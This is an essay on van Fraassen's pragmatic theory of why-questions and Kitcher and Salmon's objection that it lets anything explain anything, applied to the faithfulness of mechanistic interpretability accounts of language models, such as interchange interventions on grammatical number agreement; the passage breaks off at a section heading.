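# The objection that pragmatic theories make explanation arbitrary, applied to neural network interpretability

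## Why-questions and mechanistic accounts of networks

A theory of explanation gives the conditions under which a statement explains a fact rather than only describing or predicting it. According to pragmatic theories, these conditions depend partly on context: who asks, what they already know and what they want to find out. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out the best-known pragmatic theory in 1980. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that, without limits on which facts can count as relevant, such a theory lets almost anything explain almost anything.

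That dispute concerned science in general, but it now also applies to interpretability, the field that tries to work out how artificial neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody writes down the procedure it ends up following. Researchers reconstruct the procedure afterwards, and some hold that what makes a reconstruction a good explanation depends on who receives it. If Kitcher and Salmon are right about pragmatic theories, explanations of networks might be arbitrary in the same way. To assess that worry, we need both van Fraassen's analysis of why-questions and the experiments researchers use to test claims about a network's insides.

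### The parts of a why-question

Earlier philosophers had mostly treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Van Fraassen (1980) added a third term, context. In his view, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different why-questions in different contexts.

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which a fact must bear to the topic and contrast class to count as an answer at all.

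Whether an answer to a why-question is satisfactory depends on the question's contrast class. *The Scientific Image*, which sets out the theory, gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer "he was hungry" can explain why he ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit.

The relevance relation can change while the topic and the contrast class stay the same. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The normal answer is that they are expecting company, and the son would be impudent to reply that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. But if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears that he has caused a short circuit that bypasses the switch, the reply about the switch is the answer he needs.

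A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true when the topic P is true, the other members of the contrast class X are false, and A is true. A, which van Fraassen calls the core of the answer, must also bear the relevance relation R to P and X. The word "because" adds only the claim that A is relevant to this question in this context. Van Fraassen deliberately does not require a causal or lawlike connection in general, but R can require one if the questioner wants causes.

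Not every why-question deserves an answer. Let K be the background theory and information that the questioner and audience accept. The question *arises* in their context when K implies that the topic is true and every other member of the contrast class is false, and K does not imply that any of the question's presuppositions is false. One of those presuppositions is that at least one relevant A is true. "Why is the porch light on?" does not arise between two people who accept that it is off. K need not contain the answer, and people usually ask because it doesn't. K need not be true, so a question can arise among people who share a mistake.

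Whether an answer is good is a separate question. Van Fraassen grades an answer by how probable A is given the background knowledge K, how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives, and how A compares with rival answers, some of which may make it superfluous. Which part of K people use for this grading also depends on context. He admits he is rather less confident in this part of the theory.

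In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen restricts the candidate explanatory factors to those that accepted science already lists as relevant, and lets context choose among them. He takes an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a death in a car crash to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All of these can be true of one crash. This interest-dependent selection among relevant factors is called salience, and it gives context a much smaller role than letting it determine what is relevant in the first place. However, the formal definition of the relevance relation R doesn't include the restriction, and Kitcher and Salmon criticized this omission.

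### The tower and its shadow

Van Fraassen made relevance depend on context with a particular puzzle in mind. Given the sun's position, we can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow. Yet the height seems to explain the shadow, and not the other way around. A theory that equates explaining a fact with deducing it from laws has trouble accounting for this asymmetry. Van Fraassen proposes that it comes from R, that is, from the sort of factor people usually want when they ask. This commits him to predicting that some change of context should reverse the asymmetry.

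He argues for it with a story. The narrator, a guest at a French country house, complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, explains that he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette, making it 175 feet tall because she would have been 175 that year, and that the height determines the shadow. A housemaid later tells the narrator that the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved madly. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so in her account the shadow helps to explain the tower's height.

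How much this proves is debatable. Van Fraassen himself says that relevance in the story shifts from one sort of efficient cause to another, a person's desires. On that reading, the Chevalier's wish for a long shadow explains the tower's height. Because the wish came before the tower, a defender of purely causal explanation can accept everything the housemaid says. The story does support the weaker point that people can use the same question about the tower to ask for different sorts of fact, and that the length of the shadow belongs in some answers but not others.

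### What a mechanistic account claims

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Given "The keys next to the counter", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The example comes from Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, but the test is older. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, discussed sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with "keys" and a speaker has to ignore "cabinet".

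In the why-question, the topic is that the model continues with "are", and the contrast class consists of "are" and "is". The question arises for anyone who has run the model and seen the result. The relevance relation R is still open, so an answer might cite the training text, in which plural subjects mostly come with plural verbs. A mechanistic account uses a narrower relevance relation and makes a claim about which internal parts of the network produce the behaviour and what computation they carry out.

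The parts in question are usually parts of a hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers that an intermediate layer of the network computes for each word of the input, and that the following layers use. A mechanistic account of the example might be that some part of the hidden state at "keys" records that the subject is plural, and that later layers use this record to select the verb. The account attributes an algorithm to the network, meaning a simple procedure with named intermediate variables. Here the algorithm computes one variable, NUMBER, from the subject, then outputs "are" if NUMBER is plural and "is" if it is singular.

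Outputs alone cannot establish this. A cruder procedure that matches the verb to the first noun in the sentence also gives "are". An input like "Next to the keys, the counter" could distinguish those two, but other pairs of procedures agree on every input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, mentions the standard example from computer science, that different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps. To tell such procedures apart, a researcher has to intervene on the internal steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accordingly treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which has to answer questions about what would have happened if some internal part had taken another value. Researchers can set almost any internal value in a network and observe the result,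 which they cannot do with a brain.

### One interchange intervention

The standard way of doing this uses a pair of inputs, for example the base "The keys next to the counter" and the source "The key next to the counter".

1. Run the network on the source and record its hidden state at some layer, at the word "key".
2. Run the network on the base as far as the same layer, at the word "keys".
3. Replace the part of the base's hidden state that supposedly carries number with the corresponding part from the source, and leave the rest alone.
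4. Let the remaining layers run, and read off the verb.

This is an interchange intervention. The same intervention on the algorithm keeps the base sentence but sets NUMBER to its value on the source, which changes the output to "is". If the network now also prefers "is", the network and the algorithm agree on this intervention.

One success with this pair doesn't show much, because the sentences differ only in number and swapping the entire hidden state at that word might well have worked too. "The author near the senators" is a more demanding source. The phrase comes from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks for methods of this sort. The algorithm again predicts "is", and the swapped part should carry over the singular but nothing about authors. With "The authors near the senators" as the source, the verb should stay "are".

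Step 3 is difficult because grammatical number seldom has its own component in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state consisted of just two values, *a* and *b*, whose difference, *a* − *b*, was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, and whose sum carried everything else. Let the base state be (5, 1), with sum 6 and difference 4, and the source state (1, 3), with sum 4 and difference −2. Swapping only *b* gives (5, 3), which still reads as plural because its difference is positive. To change only grammatical number, one keeps the base's sum of 6, takes the source's difference of −2, and solves for *a* and *b*, which gives (2, 4).

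The rule that turns the pair (*a*, *b*) into a sum and a difference is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a hidden state so that parts of it can match an algorithm's variables. Researchers usually do not know the right map beforehand, so they train one until interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts, then check it on new inputs. Any limit on how flexible the map may be is a substantive assumption about networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare maps that leave the neurons as they are, rotations, and far more flexible non-linear maps. Using a rotation assumes that the network stores a concept along straight directions in the space of hidden states.

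Repeating the experiment over many pairs gives a score called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the fraction of cases in which the network's output after the intervention matches the algorithm's prediction. That prediction may or may not be good English. A middling score can also be meaningless. If the base and source agree in number in half of the pairs, swapping a part of the network that does nothing leaves every verb unchanged and still scores 50%.

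The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the interventions on the network that the map pairs with them. Changing NUMBER in the algorithm then produces the same verb as changing the aligned part of the network's hidden state. Real matches are rarely perfect, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how close they are.

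For number agreement, the evidence from interventions is strong. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examined six language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion), and found a single direction in the late layers of each that governs the choice of verb. Removing this direction pushed agreement below chance, while keeping only this direction largely preserved it. Schiffman also flipped hidden states along the direction, rather than importing a value from another sentence. After "The key next to the cabinets", the flip cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. So something in the network acts like a number variable. But the subject of this sentence is also its first noun, so the flip alone does not show whether the network was tracking the subject or the first noun.

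### Faithful and merely plausible

The explanation that a model finds the subject and makes the verb agree with it will appeal to anyone who has studied grammar, but that appeal is a fact about readers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call how convincing an explanation is to people its plausibility, and distinguish this from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They warn that a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending with an explanation could take the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

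Another of their cases bears more directly on theories that give weight to the audience. A hypothetical system highlights random content words of the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct outputs. But every highlight misdescribes what the model did, so an explanation can serve its audience well and still be false of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model.

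For mechanistic accounts, the property that matters is causal faithfulness, which means that the account describes the causes that actually produce the network's behaviour in normal operation. Normal operation is specified because an intervention can put a network into a state it would not have reached by itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. By contrast, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* takes a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures this match, to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

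No one has a direct test of whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to believe, since different sorting algorithms can produce the same output through different steps. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers use proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models.

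If the audience helps decide what counts as relevant, can two audiences hold conflicting accounts of the same network and both be right? A linguist who asks why the model writes "are" may want to hear about grammatical number, while an engineer who wants to change the behaviour needs a layer and a direction. Their relevance relations differ, but both answers can be true, just as a haemorrhage and bad brakes can both explain the same death. Now suppose one group holds that a certain part of the hidden state encodes the number of the subject, and another that the same part encodes the number of the first noun. These accounts conflict, because they imply different verbs after "Next to the keys, the counter". Van Fraassen requires the core of a true answer to be true whatever the audience wants, so if both claims are plain descriptions of the network, at most one can be correct. But a claim about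 what a part encodes relies on an alignment map and a test that somebody chose, and those choices may depend on what that person wanted to know.

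## Kitcher and Salmon's argument that anything could explain anything

Van Fraassen requires the core of an answer to be true, but he lets context determine how a true statement must bear on the topic to count as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that this leaves far too much to context. On their reading, the theory implies that "almost anything can explain almost anything". Salmon recalls in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that he studied the theory with some care between 1980 and 1985 without noticing this flaw, which emerged only in a discussion with Kitcher.

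### A relation made to order

The argument depends on the definition of a relation in logic as any set of ordered pairs. "Is the capital of", for example, is the set that contains ⟨Paris, France⟩, ⟨Lima, Peru⟩ and so on. The things paired need not have anything to do with each other. Van Fraassen's relevance relation R pairs propositions with a topic and its contrast class, and his formal definition puts no further condition on it.

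Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* gives the most compact version of the construction, which follows with an example filled in.

1. Pick any two true propositions. Let P be "the porch light is on" and let A be "Aristotle came from Stagira".
2. Take the topic and its denial as the contrast class, so X = {P, not-P}.
3. Let R contain a single pair, R = {⟨A, ⟨P, X⟩⟩}. A then bears R to the topic and contrast class, and no other proposition does.
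4. Ask the why-question Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

The direct answer to this question is that the porch light is on, rather than not on, because Aristotle came from Stagira. This meets every condition van Fraassen sets for a direct answer: A is true, the topic is true, the one alternative is false, and A bears R to the topic and contrast class. Because R has no other member, Aristotle's origins are the only possible explanation of why the porch light is on. Salmon says that A is relevant only in a "Pickwickian" sense, meaning in name only, but van Fraassen's definition requires nothing more.

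The construction requires very little of the background knowledge K. The only alternative to P is not-P and the only possible answer is A, so the question arises as long as K implies that the light is on and does not imply that Aristotle came from somewhere else. Since A is true, K could imply that he came from somewhere else only if it contained a mistake, so Kitcher asks that K contain no false proposition that excludes an answer. K need not contain A, so the question arises even among people who have no opinion about where Aristotle came from.

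Nobody has ever wanted to know about a porch light in this respect, and *The Scientific Image* describes a context as an actual occasion of speech, with a definite time and place, so perhaps no context supplies such a relation. I don't think a defender should rely much on this, because whether something explains would then depend on what people happen to have asked, and one eccentric questioner would be enough to make Aristotle's origins an explanation.

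### Whether grading the answers helps

Van Fraassen expects bad answers to be rejected at a later stage. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor warped may want to know the events that led up to it. He writes in *The Scientific Image* that this request allows answers about human error, closed switches, moisture in the switches and "even spells cast by witches", because answers are evaluated afterwards. So the construction would do little harm if his criteria for evaluating answers rated Aristotle's origins poorly.

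One of his three criteria is how probable A is given K. If K implies that A is false, he rules the answer out.

Another criterion is how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives. K already implies the topic, so given all of K the topic has probability 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore measures favouring against a part of K, written K(Q), which contains some general theories and some facts that don't imply the topic. An answer favours the topic most strongly if, together with K(Q), it implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. Otherwise, it should raise the topic's probability relative to those of the alternatives, which it can do even while making the topic less probable. Suppose the topic is the first of a thousand possible outcomes. Before the answer, the first ten outcomes have a probability of 0.099 each and the other 990 share the remaining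 0.01. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.09 and each of the other 999 outcomes has about 0.001. The topic is slightly less probable than before, but it used to be level with nine other outcomes and is now about a hundred times as probable as any other.

The remaining criterion compares A with other answers to the same question. A rival may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make A irrelevant. Van Fraassen's example of irrelevance is a university that admits a smaller proportion of women than of men. Each department admits both at about the same rate, but women tend to apply to departments that admit fewer people. "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why the university rejected her. Once we know that she applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to the probability of rejection, so "she applied in history" is the better answer. One fact can displace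 another in this way only if both answer the question. Since R determines what counts as an answer, a sufficiently narrow R excludes every rival.

Aristotle's origins do well on two of these criteria, because it is practically certain that he came from Stagira and no rival answer is relevant under R. But the information doesn't change the probability that a porch light is on, so it doesn't favour the topic at all. Van Fraassen could say that Aristotle's origins explain why the porch light is on, but very badly.

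Kitcher and Salmon close off this escape with a stronger construction, which Hardcastle, in *A Problem-Solving Account of Scientific Explanation*, sets out in detail. This time K has to contain both A and the topic P. The contrast class X can be any set of propositions in which only P is true. Let Z be the claim that at least one of the other members is true, so that K implies not-Z. For R, take logical entailment, so that a proposition bears R to the topic if the topic follows from it. Now consider the answer whose core is

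C = A, and if A then P, and not-Z.

In standard logic, "if A then P" is true whenever P is true, whatever A is. K therefore implies every part of C, and C has probability 1. C also entails the topic and the falsity of every alternative, so it favours the topic as strongly as possible. No rival can do better on probability or favouring. A rival that also entails P would make C statistically irrelevant, but C would make the rival irrelevant too, and van Fraassen counts an answer as worse only when the irrelevance isn't mutual. So C is a perfect answer by his criteria. A is an essential part of it, since "if A then P" doesn't yield P without A. A can be any truth in K, even P itself, so a fact can be part of its own perfect explanation.

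C is suspect because our only reason to believe "if A then P" is that we already know P. Van Fraassen keeps facts that imply the topic out of K(Q), but he has no similar rule for answers. He could hardly ban every answer that entails the topic, because he rates those answers highest. A narrower rule might require the conditional to state a law of nature, or the link between A and P to be causal. But either requirement would be a condition on relevance, which is what Kitcher and Salmon say he needs.

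### Kennedy's horoscope

In Kitcher and Salmon's best-known example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The topic is that he died on that day. The contrast class has 366 members, one for his death on each day of 1963 and one for his surviving the year. The relevance relation is astral influence, which they define as a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a description of the stars and planets at a person's birth and a proposition about that person's fate. The core of the answer is a true description of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth.

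Salmon argues that this answer scores as high as possible on every criterion. Astronomical records make the description practically certain. The person who gives the answer holds an astrological theory that implies Kennedy was sure to die on that day, or at least much more likely to die then than on any other, so the answer strongly favours the topic. According to astrology, the sky at birth is the main determinant of a person's fate, so no other fact could favour the topic more or make this one irrelevant.

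But the answer scores well on favouring only because of the astrologer's theory. For an audience that accepts ordinary science, K contains no astrology, so the position of Saturn in 1917 doesn't change the probability of a death in 1963. In this form, the example shows only that believers in astrology would, unsurprisingly, rate an astrological answer highly.

The version that Hardcastle reports avoids the problem by using the perfect answer, with logical consequence as the relevance relation. Its core consists of the description of the sky, the conditional "if the sky was so, Kennedy died on 22 November 1963", and denials that he died on any other day that year or survived it. This answer gets the highest rating whether or not anyone believes in astrology, but Kennedy's shoe size could now replace the description of the sky. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was alive at the end of 1962 can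 also derive the date from the denials alone. A smaller contrast class fixes this, but the example is still persuasive mostly because of the astrology, even though the formal result comes from the conditional.

### The dilemma

The obvious repair is to require every why-question to presuppose that R is a relevance relation. Salmon finds that this brings back the problems van Fraassen's theory was meant to avoid, because someone then has to say which relations qualify.

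The best-known candidate comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from premises that include a general law. Kitcher translates this into van Fraassen's terms. A bears R to the topic and contrast class if A includes a law, entails the topic and the falsity of the alternatives, and could not do so without the law. This rules out Aristotle, the porch light and C. But it still allows someone to explain a tower's height by deducing it from the length of its shadow. And if a magician casts a spell over some table salt and the salt then dissolves in water, it allows us to explain this by deducing it from the apparently lawlike truth that all hexed salt dissolves in water, even though the spell made no difference.

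Appealing to probability does not easily solve the problem either. If the probabilities are an individual's degrees of belief, then Salmon's sincere astrologer does find Kennedy's death more likely after learning about the planets. Another difficulty is choosing K(Q), the part of K to use. Van Fraassen leaves this choice to context and says in *The Scientific Image* that neither he nor the other authors he discusses can say much about how to make it. Salmon points out that Hempel's account and his own earlier one, which explained facts by statistical relevance, had faced the same difficulty.

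Van Fraassen can leave R unconstrained and accept that explanation is trivial, or he can constrain it and face the old problem of saying what makes one fact objectively relevant to another. The second option is especially difficult for him because he is a constructive empiricist. He holds that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is right about what we can observe. In his view, a theory's explanatory power is its usefulness to people with particular questions, and it gives no extra reason to think the theory true. But if some relevance relations are objectively genuine, two theories that agree about everything observable could still differ in how much they really explain. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that he would then have to recognise an objective virtue of theories beyond getting the observable facts right.

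Kitcher and Salmon distinguish a theory of the pragmatics of explanation, which describes how context shapes requests and answers, from a pragmatic theory of explanation, which claims that context is all there is to explanation. They do not reject van Fraassen's analysis of why-questions, but they think it provides only the first kind of theory. Kitcher would keep the triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ and make identifying the genuine relevance relations the central task of a theory of explanation.

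The same difficulty arises outside van Fraassen's notation. The philosopher Peter Achinstein developed a different pragmatic theory, in which explaining is a speech act that aims to make something understandable by correctly answering a question. Suppose the answer is that Nero fiddled because he was happy. Salmon asks what relation must hold between Nero's happiness and his fiddling that does not hold between Caesar's assassination and Nero's fiddling. If the theory assumes that one answer is correct and the other is not, it has not explained what makes them different.

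### The charge of misreading

Several philosophers have replied that van Fraassen did constrain relevance. They cite page 126 of *The Scientific Image*, where he lets context choose only among factors that are relevant according to accepted science. He writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Aristotle's origins are not scientifically relevant to porch lights, so on this reading Kitcher and Salmon's construction fails.

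Alan Richardson made this reply in a talk in 1992 and later in *Explanation: Pragmatics and Asymmetry* (1995). He argued that once the people in a conversation share certain theories, the relevance relation of their question has to come from the factors that are relevant according to those theories. He wrote that this "disallows Kitcher and Salmon's silly relations".

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, follow Richardson and apply the passage to the Kennedy example. Van Fraassen would reject the question because astrology is not an accepted scientific theory, and they call it a basic logical error to criticise how he would grade the answers to a question he rejects. Kitcher and Salmon had quoted the crucial part of the passage but treated it as a limit on how answers are evaluated, whereas Lloyd and Anderson think it limits which questions deserve an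 answer.

Kitcher and Salmon want to reject the Kennedy question because astral influence is not a relevance relation "in the context of twentieth-century science". Lloyd and Anderson add that this is van Fraassen's own reason for rejecting it. Scientists can find out which relations are objective only through their best theories, so a stronger notion of objectivity would not change which questions they accept or how they judge the answers.

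Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, goes further and claims that the Kennedy question cannot arise, because K contains no astrological theory. That does not follow from van Fraassen's definition, because the lack of astrological theory in K neither rules out every answer nor casts doubt on the date of Kennedy's death. Lloyd and Anderson are more careful, allowing that a question may arise even when science offers nothing to answer it with, and that it may then be wrong to give a direct answer.

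Whether the Kennedy question arises depends on how we understand astral influence. If it means a real effect of the planets on people's lives, then modern science implies that nothing stands in that relation to Kennedy's death, and van Fraassen's ordinary rule is enough to reject the question. But Kitcher and Salmon describe the relation as a set of pairs of propositions, and science gives us no grounds to deny that two propositions belong to a set somebody has defined. For relations of that kind, the defence needs the passage on page 126.

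### Definition or commentary

There is some reason to count that passage as part of van Fraassen's theory. When he begins to set out his own theory eight pages later, he says that its elements can all be found, more or less directly, in the preceding discussion. He also writes in *The Scientific Image* that a request for a scientific explanation is a demand to rely on scientific theories and experiments rather than old wives' tales.

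But the rest of the text suggests that van Fraassen does not limit relevance to what accepted science recognises. The passage sums up a survey of what other philosophers have said about causes, and he introduces it as something the survey "seems to establish". His formal definition of relevance, on page 143, does not mention accepted science. On the page before, he lets in the witches' spells and leaves it to the evaluation of answers to deal with them, which he could not have done if he had already excluded everything that science does not recognise as relevant. At the end of the chapter he adds that an explanation is called scientific because its information comes from science and a scientific theory guides the evaluation, not because of the sort of information it contains.

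Van Fraassen comes close to restricting R in one other place, where he discusses the logic of relevance and suggests that R might derive from a request for facts of a certain sort, such as facts about atomic structure or a person's medical history. This makes R look less like an arbitrary list of pairs. But facts about where Aristotle came from are also facts of a certain sort, and van Fraassen does not say which sorts a questioner may ask for.

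Van Fraassen therefore states the limit only in his commentary, so the objection is sound against the theory as he defined it. It is much weaker as a claim about what he believed. Salmon says that van Fraassen was plainly not proposing an "anything goes" theory, and that his informal remarks had hidden the gap in the formal account. A sympathetic reader can add the limit to the definition, which leaves the question of how much of the problem remains.

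Some of the objection remains because scientific theories often do not specify what is relevant to what. The equation relating a tower's height to the length of its shadow can be used to calculate either from the other. Meteorologists know that a falling barometer goes with storms, but the reading does not explain the storm. Identifying the relevant factors requires interpreting the accepted theory, and philosophers have argued for decades about how to do that. Cani regards this as a task for science rather than philosophy, which may be right, but the task remains unfinished.

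Lloyd and Anderson also restrict which theories count. They imagine a study in which one member of a group developed lung cancer, and a questioner asks what in that person's smoking history explains it. Jane, who accepts the biomedical evidence on smoking, answers that he smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick is convinced that smoking is irrelevant. If his only source is a tarot reader, he is not entitled to reject the question and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer. If he justifiably holds a scientific theory that excludes smoking, he may reject the question. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the account much less pragmatic than the formal definition of R suggested, because relevance now depends on the evidence for a theory rather than on interests alone or whatever a group happens to believe.

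Hardcastle tries to answer the objection without restricting relevance. He draws on experiments by the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe, who asked people to rate every fifteen seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose gradually for algebra problems, but for puzzles that require insight they stayed low until seconds before the solution. Hardcastle identifies this sudden insight with understanding, and holds that a question calls for an explanation only if answering it takes a nontrivial search. The made-to-order questions fail this condition because stating the relation gives away the answer. But the same relation could set a hard puzzle for someone who had not seen the list, and a long astrological calculation might end in a flash of insight. Hardcastle accepts that false and discredited theories can explain. His condition removes the triviality, but it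 gives no reason to think that the astrologer is wrong about Kennedy.

Cani accepts a similar consequence for van Fraassen, that astral influence would be a legitimate relevance relation in a context where astrology is an accepted theory. The two sides are closer here than the polemics suggest. Kitcher and Salmon allow that the genuine relevance relations may vary with the branch of science and its stage of development, though they insist that some relations are not genuine at any stage of any science. Once accepted theories limit R, it is no longer true that anything can explain anything, and the remaining disagreement is a narrower one about error. Van Fraassen requires A to be true, so a community that has the date of Kennedy's birth wrong gives a false answer even by its own standards of relevance. But if the community is wrong about the influence of the planets, its answer is still an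 explanation in that context under the amended theory, and only people who accept better theories have grounds for rejecting the question.

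## What could make relevance objective

To rule out made-to-order questions, a pragmatic theory needs a limit on the relevance relation R that does not depend on the person asking. Philosophers have looked for one in accepted science, in an ideal and complete explanation, in physical causation, and in what would happen under intervention. An adequate limit must exclude Aristotle's origins as an explanation of the porch light, but still allow a father to want different facts about that light on different evenings. It must also have acceptable implications for people who are mistaken about what is relevant to what, which is a harder test.

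### Accepted science

Lloyd and Anderson argue that accepted science is the only limit on relevance that anyone needs. They compare van Fraassen's account with a rival that adds objective relevance relations, and ask how scientists following each account would decide whether a request for an explanation is legitimate, give explanations, and judge how good they are. They conclude that the two accounts are equivalent in all three activities, because both groups of scientists have to learn what is relevant from the best available theories.

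Suppose Jane accepts the biomedical evidence in the smoking study and also believes that smoking is related to cancer in a way that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. This belief gives her no new evidence, so she accepts the same question and gives the same answer as she would without it.

The equivalence is narrower than it may seem. Lloyd and Anderson allow that a theory of explanation might serve other purposes, and they aim only to show that a constructive empiricist has no reason, by her own standards, to want more than accepted science. A realist will still ask what makes Jane's explanation correct. Lloyd and Anderson expect the constructive empiricist to reject that question, just as she rejects demands for an explanation of nature's observable regularities.

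But accepted theory can be false. Suppose Dick rejects the question about smoking because he justifiably holds a scientific theory that excludes it, and the theory is wrong. He has acted reasonably, but he has refused a question that Jane has just answered truthfully. When his colleagues later drop the theory, they will want to say that smoking had been causing cancer all along and that they had been wrong. Lloyd and Anderson can allow this, since it then follows from what the colleagues accept. But under their account, only the later change of theory makes the earlier refusal a mistake. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, takes the stronger view that a theory that leaves out a variable affecting the chances of an outcome is wrong about why the outcome occurs, even before anyone notices the omission.

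Sometimes there is no theory to consult. In 1976, people fell ill after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and, as Salmon recalls, nobody could explain this satisfactorily until investigators identified the *Legionella* bacterium and found its source. Until then, "I don't know" was the right answer under Lloyd and Anderson's rule, and a sensible one. Accepted science also helped the investigators decide what sort of thing to look for, such as an infection or a poison. But they were looking for whatever had made people ill, and the bacterium had done so before any theory included it. None of the three activities that Lloyd and Anderson compare includes finding out which factors matter.

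### An ideal text

Salmon hoped that an idea in Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) could make relevance objective. Railton's problem was that people accept very short explanations. Someone who asks why a Geiger counter is clicking may be satisfied to hear that the rock beside it contains uranium, although this answer includes no law or mechanism. Railton wanted to count it as an explanation while still holding that science aims at something much fuller.

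He calls the fuller account an ideal explanatory text. For a chance event, such as the decay of a uranium nucleus, the text derives from quantum physics a law that gives the probability of decay in a given time, applies it to that nucleus, and adds that the nucleus decayed. For the outcome of a causal process, the text describes every link in the causal network that led to it, including the mechanisms and the derivations of the laws, at every level of analysis. If time is infinitely divisible, the text is infinite. Nobody has to write it, because the aim is to be able to fill in any part that somebody might want. For example, a cosmologist may mainly want the part about where the chemicals in a laboratory came from, which may not interest a chemist.

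A statement carries explanatory information if someone who understood its terms, but did not know the text, could use it to answer questions about the text more accurately. Statements can carry more or less of this information. Saying that a muon, a short-lived particle, decayed because it was unstable gives a little, since it rules out a collision. In Railton's example of a more informative answer, a milkweed plant survives a dose of herbicide. The spraying cut its chance of lasting another day from 99.99% to 5%, and by luck it lived. The spraying belongs in the text even though it made survival less likely, whereas van Fraassen would rate an answer citing it lower for failing to favour the topic.

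Salmon thought the idea of an ideal explanatory text could settle much of the dispute between pragmatists and their critics. The text contains everything relevant to the event being explained, regardless of who is asking, and context determines which part is worth conveying. The positions of the planets at Kennedy's birth are not in the text for his death, so no context can make them explain his death.

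Kitcher states a causal version of the idea in van Fraassen's terms. Let A* be the complete causal story of why the topic P is true and the other members of the contrast class X are false. Each why-question adds a condition C, which specifies the information the questioner wants. A proposition A answers the question if it follows logically from A*, satisfies C, and is not a truth of logic. Kitcher places no restriction on C, so the physician and the carriage-builder can each choose their own condition when they ask about the same car crash, but neither can add anything to A*.

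Railton's and Kitcher's accounts still admit some trivial answers. Railton concedes that "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words of English" would count as explanatory information. He considers requiring the information to concern the text's content rather than its form, but that would exclude the informative fact that a text is probabilistic in form, so he tolerates the example and ranks it close to zero. Kitcher's definition has a similar consequence, because "the switch was closed or Aristotle came from Stagira" follows from any story in which the switch was closed. This is a much milder fault than counting Aristotle's origins alone as an explanation of the porch light.

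Lloyd and Anderson object that nobody has independent access to the text. Our only idea of what it contains comes from current science, so two scientists who disagree about relevance cannot consult the text to settle their dispute. Railton agrees that we often cannot tell how much explanatory information an answer carries, but he holds that the answer carries it whether or not we recognise this.

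The objection shows that the ideal text is useless as a test, but it leaves open whether there is something for an explanation to be right or wrong about. Van Fraassen requires the core of an answer to be true, and for most answers people can judge this only through evidence and theory. If the lack of independent access were enough reason to reject the ideal text, it would also be enough to reject van Fraassen's requirement.

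More seriously, the text records what is relevant but doesn't determine it. Salmon describes it as setting out all the causal and lawful connections that are relevant to an event, so anyone compiling it would already need to know which connections those are. Railton replies that laws and mechanisms belong in it, but he admits that he has nothing very definite to say about what elucidating a mechanism involves. He advises asking scientists whether a particular model belongs, and accepting any disagreement among them. The text therefore needs support from a theory of causation.

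### Causal processes

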